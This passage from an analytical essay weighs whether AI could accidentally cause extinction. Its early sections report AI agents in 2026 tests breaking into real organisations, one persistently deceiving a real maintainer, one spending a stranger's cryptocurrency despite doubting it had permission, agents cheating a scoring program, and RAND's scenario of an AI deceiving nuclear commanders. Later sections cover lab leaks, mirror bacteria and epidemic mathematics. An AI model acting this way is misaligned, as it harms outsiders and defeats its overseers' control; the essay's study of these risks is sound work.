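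Such tests need to separate indifference from clumsiness. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) excludes cases where an agent understands what the user wants but makes a mistake in carrying it out. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) targets agents that understand a rule and break it to improve a performance figure. Knowingly breaking a rule that protects other people is closer to incidental harm than making such a mistake is.

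*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks and found that they often pursued a goal regardless of whether it was safe or even feasible. Smaller models seemed safer only because they were less able to finish what they started, so the problem may be easier to see in more capable models. Telling the models to consider the context or reflect before acting helped only a little.

Outside the laboratory, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Agents deleted files in 39% of them, sometimes wiping whole drives, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that recorded when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The reports include deliberate exploits as well as accidents, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than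 a lost note, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cause such harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) suggests that users miss such damage partly because an agent that has finished its task appears to have behaved correctly.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported an early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, then spent six days in total at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of extinction risk appeared earlier. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

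METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

The evidence about motive is limited. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, says that nearly all the data came from a single week and that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

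If METR is right, the agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose, much as the ball bearing factory's AI takes farmland on purpose, but the harm to the company was a side effect of pursuing their goal. The break-in was an accident only in the sense that OpenAI did not intend it.

### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were trying to complete hacking exercises against fictional targets, but a misconfigured test had given them access to the real internet.

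All three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The incidents therefore seem to have begun as mistakes. But *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the models reacted differently from one another once they encountered evidence that the targets were real.

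Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and the law firm Lowenstein notes that six were affected, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July, when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, so they didn't escape from anything. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world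 harm.

AISI asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. It still called one sequence the clearest case it had seen of an agent persistently, and perhaps deceptively, targeting a real person without being specifically told to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this pattern "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted.

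Anthropic published its own review of Mythos 5's behaviour on October 23. While trying to retrieve data from a simulated network, the model had tried to deceive a real software maintainer. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found the model very hard to divert from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. Ignorance explains that persistence less easily than it explains the start of the July incidents.

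### Later disclosures

In October, OpenAI published four more cases from June, bringing its public list to 19. According to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a news report from the Romanian outlet Financiarul, one model used a stranger's cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the wallet's details were public and somebody might steal the money anyway. Another model took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had blocked its first request. Its reasoning included doubts about the ethics of this at several stages, but it continued.

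Financiarul also describes a hypothesis from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio about the Hugging Face attack. If a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, it rewards it, and training makes the agent more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the answers marked some of them correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained the data. If Bengio is right, developers could be accidentally training their models to disregard outsiders, and better scoring would reduce that disregard.

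In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

The full number of incidents is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were still investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that count is a poor guide to how serious each one was. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says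 that all large developers face such risks.

### How much can this tell us about a superintelligence?

Many of these agents were under instructions to break into computers, and their testers, who had left real ones within reach, share the blame. The rates from these tests therefore don't apply to agents doing ordinary work. The office tasks and the false police tip are better evidence about that, and the harm there was small or absent.

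Faulty tests don't explain why some agents carried on after learning that their targets were real. Pinker argues that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence. The model that used the stranger's wallet understood enough to raise the question of permission, and it spent the money anyway. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, but the case fits the distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. It is also evidence against the idea that an AI that understands what people want would automatically act on it.

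An agent that disregards a company's security won't necessarily disregard human life. None of these tests made an agent choose between its score and anyone's survival, so they can't show whether a misaligned AI would have even the very small motive that Christiano and Greenblatt think might be enough to save people. Most runs had no violations, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to what people want, though training to follow rules could also explain it.

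It isn't clear whether more capable models will behave better. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs, compared with 17.4% for its smaller version. Anthropic says its newer models are less prone to destructive actions than Mythos 5. But a more capable agent can do more damage in the runs that go wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had to be skilled to do it.

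People contained all the known incidents, and none involved biology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to make developers stop and repair a system before giving it more power, and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access. But Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company started looking only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI discovered three of its four June cases in August or September. These delays were tolerable because the damage did not grow before the companies discovered it. If an agent had released something that could spread by itself, people might not have been able to contain it two or three months later.

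## How could a dangerous organism be made without anyone wanting it?

An organism that can spread is harder to recover than a stolen file, and its makers may not know it is dangerous until it has left the laboratory. In the factory example, the AI's mistake began with research into a cheaper way to treat waste. Such research could go wrong if a project with a harmless aim produced an unexpectedly harmful result, if an organism already known to be dangerous escaped, or if an AI designed something to meet an objective that its developers got wrong.

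Human laboratories have had harmful surprises and escapes for more than a century. Nobody has reported an AI designing a dangerous organism by mistake, so the best evidence on that risk comes from software errors and from what AI can now do in biology.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses *biosafety* to mean preventing accidental exposure, release or harm in legitimate research, and *biosecurity* to mean mainly preventing deliberate or unauthorised harm. Accidental extinction falls under biosafety, but most tests of AI in biology are about biosecurity.

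### A contraceptive for mice

Australia suffers from plagues of mice, and around the end of the 1990s scientists there tried to develop a virus that would make mice infertile. They altered mousepox, which causes a disease in mice similar to smallpox, but the altered virus killed laboratory mice instead. The scientists warned that they might have accidentally created a killer virus and that others could use similar techniques to make microbes deadly to people, according to the Associated Press report *Scientists Warn of Deadly Virus* (News On 6, 2001).

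According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the researchers had told reviewers beforehand that the virus might kill the mice. They thought this unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. A biosafety committee at CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, and a government advisory committee both reviewed the proposal, and neither raised any issue beyond routine containment. Ron Jackson, one of the lead researchers, later pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect.

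The team consulted colleagues and two eminent smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the findings, and published them in February 2001. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the public reacted so strongly that concern about weapons overshadowed the original purpose, and CSIRO ended the project early.

So neither a benign aim nor expert review prevented the experiment from producing a lethal virus. People had identified the danger but judged it improbable. An AI system that had connected the four earlier papers might have rated the lethal outcome as more likely, which is one reason to think AI could make such research safer. The experiment was also far from a catastrophe, because the virus stayed in the laboratory and mousepox doesn't infect people.

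### Escapes of known hazards

In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California produced a polio vaccine that was meant to contain only inactivated virus, but some batches contained live virus. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that 164 people were severely paralysed and 10 died. Some victims had never had the vaccine and caught polio from people who had. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, although the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had presented evidence that the inactivation method was ineffective.

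Manufacturers of a horse vaccine made much the same mistake for decades. From the late 1930s to the early 1970s, live virus left in the vaccine caused many outbreaks of the mosquito-borne disease that the vaccine was supposed to prevent. The manufacturers switched to a weakened strain in 1973, and large outbreaks stopped for nearly 20 years. Then in 1995 the disease infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus was identical to one that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had probably escaped from there.

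In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to Dhawan and colleagues, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machinery then ran for several hours. Workers had complained earlier about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the real numbers are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

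Soviet officials blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the government had hidden the truth (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The biologist Matthew Meselson led investigations in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the plant, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died further along the same line.

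Sverdlovsk resembles the partly accidental case in which an AI makes a dangerous organism to use as a threat and then loses control of it. Nobody meant to release the anthrax, but a large amount existed because a state was producing it as a weapon. The outbreak had a natural limit because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

In 1977, a type of flu that had disappeared from people in 1957 reappeared in north-eastern China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. It mostly affected people under about 25, who were too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950, although a flu virus that had been circulating for a quarter of a century should have changed a great deal. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the virus had been in storage and most likely came from a laboratory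 accident or escaped from a live-vaccine trial.

Dhawan and colleagues treat a laboratory release as established and say that scientists had widely accepted it by 2010. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that such theories remain unconfirmed. Nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial, so "probable" seems the right word. If this explanation is correct, research or vaccine work meant to protect people has already started one pandemic. The illness was mild in most of the young people who caught it, and estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

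### How often do laboratories infect people?

Canada has unusually complete figures because its licensed laboratories must report accidental exposures to the government. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) analyses nine years of these reports. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture, and publishes yearly totals. For the rest of the world, researchers depend on published reports. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) collects these.

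| Where and when | Events counted | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2016–2024 | 1,058 people affected by exposure incidents | 36 confirmed or suspected infections |
| United States, 2024 | 273 reports of releases | No illness, death or transmission |
| Worldwide, 2000–2024 | 250 published reports | 712 infections, with at least 13 deaths |
| Worldwide, 1901–2024 | 70 reported leaks | 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths |

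Canada's 36 infections come to about four a year among roughly 1,000 licensed facilities. The worldwide figures are certainly too low, because many infections go unreported. They also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories or experiments there are.

The Canadian data also suggest that the most harmful accidents often go unnoticed. Among the people who became infected, 31% did not know how they had been exposed, compared with 10% of those who stayed well. Only 11% of the infected group had preventive treatment within a week, compared with 30% of the others. The infected group was small, and treatment may not explain the difference, but workers who don't know they were exposed can't ask for treatment or stay at home.

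People cause most of these accidents. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, found human factors, such as cutting corners or losing concentration, in 62% of that year's 71 confirmed incidents. An international study cited by *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* attributed 69% of laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021 to procedural errors.

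Escapes are therefore common enough that anyone planning a dangerous project should expect one eventually. This is good evidence about *F*, the start of a hazardous process, but poor evidence about *Q*, humanity's chance of surviving one. Nearly all of these outbreaks stayed small, but nearly all involved organisms that people had lived with for a long time, so we can't infer from them what would happen with a new one.

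### An objective with the wrong sign

In 2019, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-2 language model to write text that people would rate highly. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so text that people would like less received a higher reward. The bug also reversed the sign of a second term in the objective, which kept the text fluent. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish. The people rating the text had been told to give very low scores to anything sexually explicit, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

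The same project contained a less spectacular mistake. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the company had asked people judging summaries to check only that they were accurate. The judges preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the models learned to copy. The instructions to the judges had left out something the researchers wanted, and no bug was involved.

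Both errors have counterparts in biology. The factory's AI might score microbes on how quickly they cleaned up waste and leave out their effect on people. Or it might include safety in the score with the wrong sign. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers deliberately reversed this part of its objective, it listed tens of thousands of toxic candidates within hours.

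A reversed sign in an AI's objective is more dangerous than a missing term. An AI that ignores how its microbes affect people isn't searching for lethal ones, and most microbes that are good at cleaning up waste would be harmless to people or would die outside the factory. A reversed sign can make an AI search for the worst result it can find, but only if the AI was already measuring danger. Systems built to predict biological hazards therefore need particularly careful checks.

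OpenAI's mistake was also easy to see once somebody looked, and the model had produced only text. A biological design has to be built before it can hurt anyone, which normally gives people time to examine it. That protection weakens if the same AI orders the materials, runs the experiments and decides whether the results look right.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life mostly uses one form of each. For example, its proteins are made from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. Chemists make individual mirror-image molecules because they tend to be more stable and may make better drugs. Some scientists hoped to eventually build an entire mirror-image bacterium, partly to make such molecules more easily and partly to learn how life works.

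In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. The group included immunologists, plant scientists and researchers who had been working towards mirror-image cells. They feared that the defences of people, animals and plants might not recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread through many ecosystems. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that funders refuse to support the work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules that stopped short of making an organism.

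Scientists held international meetings on mirror-image life in 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating it. But the chemist Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image versions of biological molecules, has argued that a mirror organism is still a long way off and that fear of one should not hold back useful molecular work. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough food it could digest. The 2024 group considered this objection but thought that some mirror bacteria would probably survive.

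Nobody can safely test the central claim, because the decisive experiment would be to make the organism. Chan and colleagues describe immune evasion by mirror organisms as a hypothesis. The case still matters because the aim was benign, and the research might have caused a disaster by succeeding, without any mistake in the laboratory.

It is also a case in which people stopped in time, once specialists in several fields had compared what they knew and recognized the danger. That was years after others had first proposed the idea. An AI with broad knowledge might recognize the danger much sooner, but one that was much better at chemistry than at ecology might build the organism before recognizing it.

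### What AI can do in biology now

*Genome-design models* learn patterns from large collections of DNA sequences and can propose new sequences. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. A later analysis found that such designs succeeded only when they were fairly close to existing sequences. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. They also stress that writing a genome, building a living organism from it and producing something dangerous are very different achievements.

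AI is also beginning to do laboratory work. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories that combine an AI's reasoning with robots that carry out experiments. In some of this research, the scientist does little more than set the objective, prompt the AI and supervise it. One robotic system that Chan and colleagues discuss can write its own instructions, notice errors in procedure and grow cells about as well as a person.

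AI has helped beginners less with physical laboratory work than with tasks done on computers. In a randomised trial reported in 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biological tasks, some using language models from mid-2025 and some using only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The groups were similar in size, so this was a difference of about one person, and it was not statistically significant. Participants with AI made modestly more progress on some intermediate steps. In another 2026 study, of tasks done entirely on computers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

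The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its newer models had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

### Why misuse tests say little about accidents

The novice trial and Anthropic's threshold are both about what people could do with AI if they meant to cause harm. Someone trying to estimate the risk of an accident needs different information. The expected number of accidental releases in a year is roughly

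*N* × *p* × *e*,

where *N* is the number of experiments, *p* is the chance that an experiment involves or creates something dangerous to people, and *e* is the chance that it then gets out. A test of whether a beginner can complete a difficult procedure measures none of the three. Skilled staff in a well-equipped laboratory might have an accident with an AI that gives beginners no help at all.

Safeguards against misuse can also miss accidents. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the mousepox team wanted a contraceptive, and a request for help making one might have sounded reasonable. An AI running its own laboratory might never receive a suspicious request.

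Tests of misuse provide some indirect reassurance. If AI can't yet help experts who are trying to make a new and exceptionally dangerous organism, it probably won't make one by chance either. Few legitimate projects would come close to making one, since, as one commenter on a recent essay about AI and biology noted, a pathogen that could end the world has no other use. The mousepox result shows that research can produce an unusually lethal virus by accident, but not whether any disease could kill every human being.

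This reassurance will weaken as AI improves. Once a system can design working organisms that are very different from known ones, the number of experiments it runs and the quality of its safety checks will matter more than whether it can help a terrorist.

### Would faster research be more dangerous?

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to people who want superintelligence soon so that it can protect humanity from engineered diseases. It argues that nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that ordinary scientific progress will eventually provide the knowledge. AI would bring that day closer by speeding up biology in general, even if every model refused to help with weapons. The author doesn't believe that scientists could advance the whole field without learning the dangerous parts.

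Most of the essay is about a scientist who wants to create a pathogen that kills everyone, but it allows that a laboratory might create one by accident. Its most useful distinction for accidents is between risk per unit of research and risk per unit of time. Suppose AI compresses a century of biology research into ten years without changing the risk of each experiment. The total risk is the same, but the risk in each year is ten times as high. Regulators who take five years to respond to a new danger would miss half of that research, instead of the 5% they would have missed at the old pace.

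One reader objected that the essay assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the means of managing it. In computer security, this reader noted, defenders with even a short head start can use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Another thought that some governments might already be able to make a world-ending pathogen, in which case AI would not be creating the risk. This reader also objected that similar reasoning would have condemned the internet in 1995, since the internet also made scientific knowledge easier to obtain. A third largely agreed with the essay but thought it treated speed as the only thing people could choose, when they could also direct AI towards monitoring and defence.

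The first objection is the most important for accidents. AI might lower *p* by predicting which experiments are dangerous, or lower *e* by preventing the human errors behind most laboratory infections. If it ran ten times as many experiments, it would have to make *p* × *e* ten times smaller to keep the number of releases the same. That seems achievable for known hazards, since robots don't get tired and take shortcuts, and a system that checks every step could catch many procedural errors.

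The comparison with computer security is weaker for unknown hazards. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can fix people's immune systems that quickly. Defenders would also need to know what they were defending against. If an AI's prediction of danger is wrong, running more experiments gives the error more chances to cause harm.

Automation might also remove a warning sign. When an organism escapes from a conventional laboratory, the first person to fall ill is often someone who works there, and doctors can ask what that person was handling. A laboratory run by robots has no staff to infect, which eliminates the most common kind of accident. But if an organism escaped through a vent or a drain, the first patient might be a stranger with no known connection to the laboratory.

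### Rules and DNA screening

Biosafety rules require laboratories that handle dangerous organisms to use stronger containment for more serious hazards. In *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a report for the US Congress, Kuiken (2024) describes an American system that combines general guidelines, the Federal Select Agent Program and separate rules for genetic research. A new federal policy on risky biological research was then about to take effect, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it. Rules also differ between countries, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* calls for global standards.

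An AI that designs an organism on a computer would usually have to order the physical DNA from a company. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, because companies can check an order before the design becomes a real molecule. Screening could catch an AI that ordered part of a known pathogen without recognising it. It is less useful against dangers that nobody has discovered, because companies wouldn't know what to look for.

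These safeguards work best while people control the laboratories and the supplies. A company can refuse to sell DNA to an AI, and an inspector can close the AI's laboratory, but a superintelligence that had already taken over could make its own DNA and ignore the inspector. Protection against an accidental release would then depend mainly on how careful the AI chose to be.

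## Could a disease kill every human being?

If an AI's precautions failed and a lethal organism escaped from its laboratory, the outbreak might kill more people than any war in history. But humanity would go extinct only if the disease also killed the people on remote islands and at polar research stations. Epidemics normally end long before that, partly because they run out of people to infect and partly because people change how they live.

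### Why epidemics stop

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, *R0*, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. The growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. Once two-thirds of the population have caught the disease, two of the three people whom a new case would have infected are already immune or dead, so each case leads to only one more. The epidemic then shrinks, although many more people catch the disease before it ends.

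A standard formula, the final-size equation, gives the share of the population, *z*, that catches the disease before it dies out:

*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 · *z*)

In a population of *N* people, *zN* people catch the disease, and each has on average R0 contacts close enough to pass it on. That makes R0 · *z* · *N* risky contacts in total, or R0 · *z* per person. If the contacts fall at random, the chance that a person has none is exp(−R0 · *z*). People with none escape infection, and they make up 1 − *z* of the population.

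When R0 is 3, *z* is about 0.94. In a world of 8.2 billion people, roughly 490 million would never catch the disease.

| R0 | Share infected | People never infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 57 million |

Some infected people would also recover. If R0 were 3 and the disease killed nine in ten people who caught it, about 1.26 billion people would survive.

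The equation doesn't guarantee that anyone would survive, however. For a disease as contagious as measles, it predicts that almost everyone will be infected. It also assumes that people mix evenly, so that a shepherd in Mongolia is as likely as a Londoner to meet an infected Londoner. Real people mostly meet their neighbours, families and colleagues, and some communities have few visitors. When measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, after an absence of 65 years, it infected about 6,000 of the 7,800 inhabitants. Some of the others were old enough to have had it before, and some lived in villages that had kept visitors out.

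The equation also assumes that people keep up their usual contacts while others die. If they halved their contacts from the start, a disease with an R0 of 3 would spread like one with an R0 of 1.5, and the number who escaped infection would rise from 490 million to 3.4 billion. Isolation can protect a whole community. In the 1918 flu pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and had no flu deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of around 11,000 people, had no local spread of Covid-19 until late 2022.

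If one person in 10,000 lived in a place that kept a disease out, 820,000 people would escape it, no matter how contagious or deadly it was elsewhere. But isolation has to begin before the disease arrives and last until the danger has passed, and a community that imports food or fuel may have to open its port before then.

### Animals that died out

Past extinctions provide some evidence on whether disease can destroy a whole species. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a survey that attributed only 31 of 833 recorded animal and plant extinctions (just under 4%) to infectious disease. They think the true share is higher, because the evidence usually disappears with the species and disease often acts together with other causes, such as habitat loss.

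In simple models, a disease that needs close contact dies out before its host does. As animals die, the survivors live further apart and meet less often, until each case infects fewer than one other on average. McCallum and colleagues draw on a review by the ecologists de Castro and Bolker for three situations in which a disease can still drive its host extinct. Another species may carry the disease without dying of it and keep reinfecting the vulnerable one. Contact may not fall as numbers do, for example because animals seek each other out to mate. Or the population may already be so small that a little bad luck is enough to wipe it out.

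The second exception changes the mathematics. Suppose everyone who catches a disease dies, and each survivor still meets as many living people every day as before. The dead no longer take up those meetings, so the sick keep meeting people they can infect. In this model, an epidemic with an R0 above 1 continues until nobody is left. The final-size equation doesn't give this result because it counts the dead as if they still took up a share of everyone's contacts. Real contact rates would probably fall between these two assumptions, since people gather for help and company but also avoid anyone who might be ill.

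The best-documented case of a disease wiping out a mammal species comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. According to *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013), ships accidentally brought black rats to the island in 1899. Within five years, the numbers of both native rat species had fallen steeply, and people saw the normally nocturnal animals wandering by day. By 1908, both species seemed to be extinct. Researchers later tested museum specimens of the native rats. Some of those collected after 1899 contained DNA from a parasite that black rats carry, but none collected earlier did. Every specimen of one species, the bulldog rat, dated from before the black rats arrived, so the conclusion that disease killed it off is an inference. MacPhee and Greenwood knew of no other study that had established disease as the main cause of a mammal species'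 extinction.

Amphibians have suffered far more. A fungus that causes the skin disease chytridiomycosis has driven more than 70 species to extinction and endangered about 500 others, more than any other known pathogen of vertebrates. McCallum and colleagues explain that it spread around the world from the Korean peninsula, largely through the trade in amphibians. It can keep killing a vulnerable species that has become rare, because it spreads through water and tolerant species carry it. Some affected species now show signs of recovery. The fungus is the best evidence that disease can cause extinctions across whole continents, but it wiped out many species, many of which lived in small areas, rather than a single species that lived everywhere.

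At least 12 species of land birds disappeared from Hawaii around the start of the twentieth century, probably in large part because of malaria carried by introduced mosquitoes. Several others survive only in refuges high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. In central Asia, a bacterial disease has killed up to 60% of all saiga antelopes in a single outbreak, yet the species still exists.

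A population may also adapt. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* describes models in which the hosts of a new disease evolve resistance, die out, or outlast the infection without evolving. Genes linked to resistance have evolved quickly in Tasmanian devils, which are threatened with extinction by a contagious cancer. People reproduce too slowly for evolution to help much during a pandemic, although some people might already be resistant.

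MacPhee and Greenwood think a single outbreak could kill off a species only under the most extreme conditions. They think it much more likely that repeated outbreaks would weaken a population over years and something else would then wipe it out. A very lethal disease normally runs out of new hosts and leaves a few scattered or immune survivors.

### How people differ from rats and frogs

The Christmas Island rats lived on a single island of about 135 square kilometres and couldn't leave. People live on every continent, in deserts, on mountains and on thousands of islands. Even a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people, far more than the population most large mammal species have ever reached. Unlike other animals, people can also learn of a distant outbreak, work out how the disease spreads and avoid it before anyone nearby falls ill.

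Modern life makes people more vulnerable in some ways. Aircraft can carry an infection between continents in a day. Most people also depend on strangers for food, water and medicine, so an outbreak could kill many who never caught the disease by disrupting these supplies. But warnings travel faster than passengers, and the communities with the fewest outside connections are often best able to live without them.

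The arguments about contact and isolation work best for an ordinary epidemic, in which each case comes from another. They are weaker for an organism that can survive without people. If it lived permanently in soil, water or other animals, a community could stay on its island for years and its members could still encounter it when they left. That possibility is one reason mirror bacteria worried scientists so much, although nobody knows whether such bacteria could thrive everywhere people can live.

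Experts who rank global dangers usually don't count pandemics as extinction threats. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed pandemics among 17 leading threats to health, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission saw "extinction potential" this century in only two threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, and considered both unlikely. It counted as malicious use both the design of biological weapons and a loss of control in which AI systems come to seek to disempower or eliminate people.

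Past pandemics can't settle whether a disease could kill every human being. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that human extinction would take events that have been extremely improbable or have never happened. Estimating the risk from a new organism therefore means reasoning about conditions outside the historical record, so any estimate is deeply uncertain in both directions.

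### The RAND study

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, described it in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

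The researchers tried to prove themselves wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), not whether it would want to. They did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

Nuclear weapons came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The nine nuclear-armed states have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. Vermeer says that even if an AI aimed the weapons at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive. He expects that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the *nuclear winter*, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail.

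RAND also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people in charge, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. According to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND concluded that existing safeguards rule this out "at present", but that this could change if AI entered the chain of command. *The Lancet*'s commission thinks a nuclear war could cause extinction, so it evidently rates the danger of such a war more highly than RAND does.

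Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. This calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease, so it is more pessimistic than the final-size equation. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in about two million. Even so, RAND could not rule out extinction from a deliberate biological campaign.

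Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

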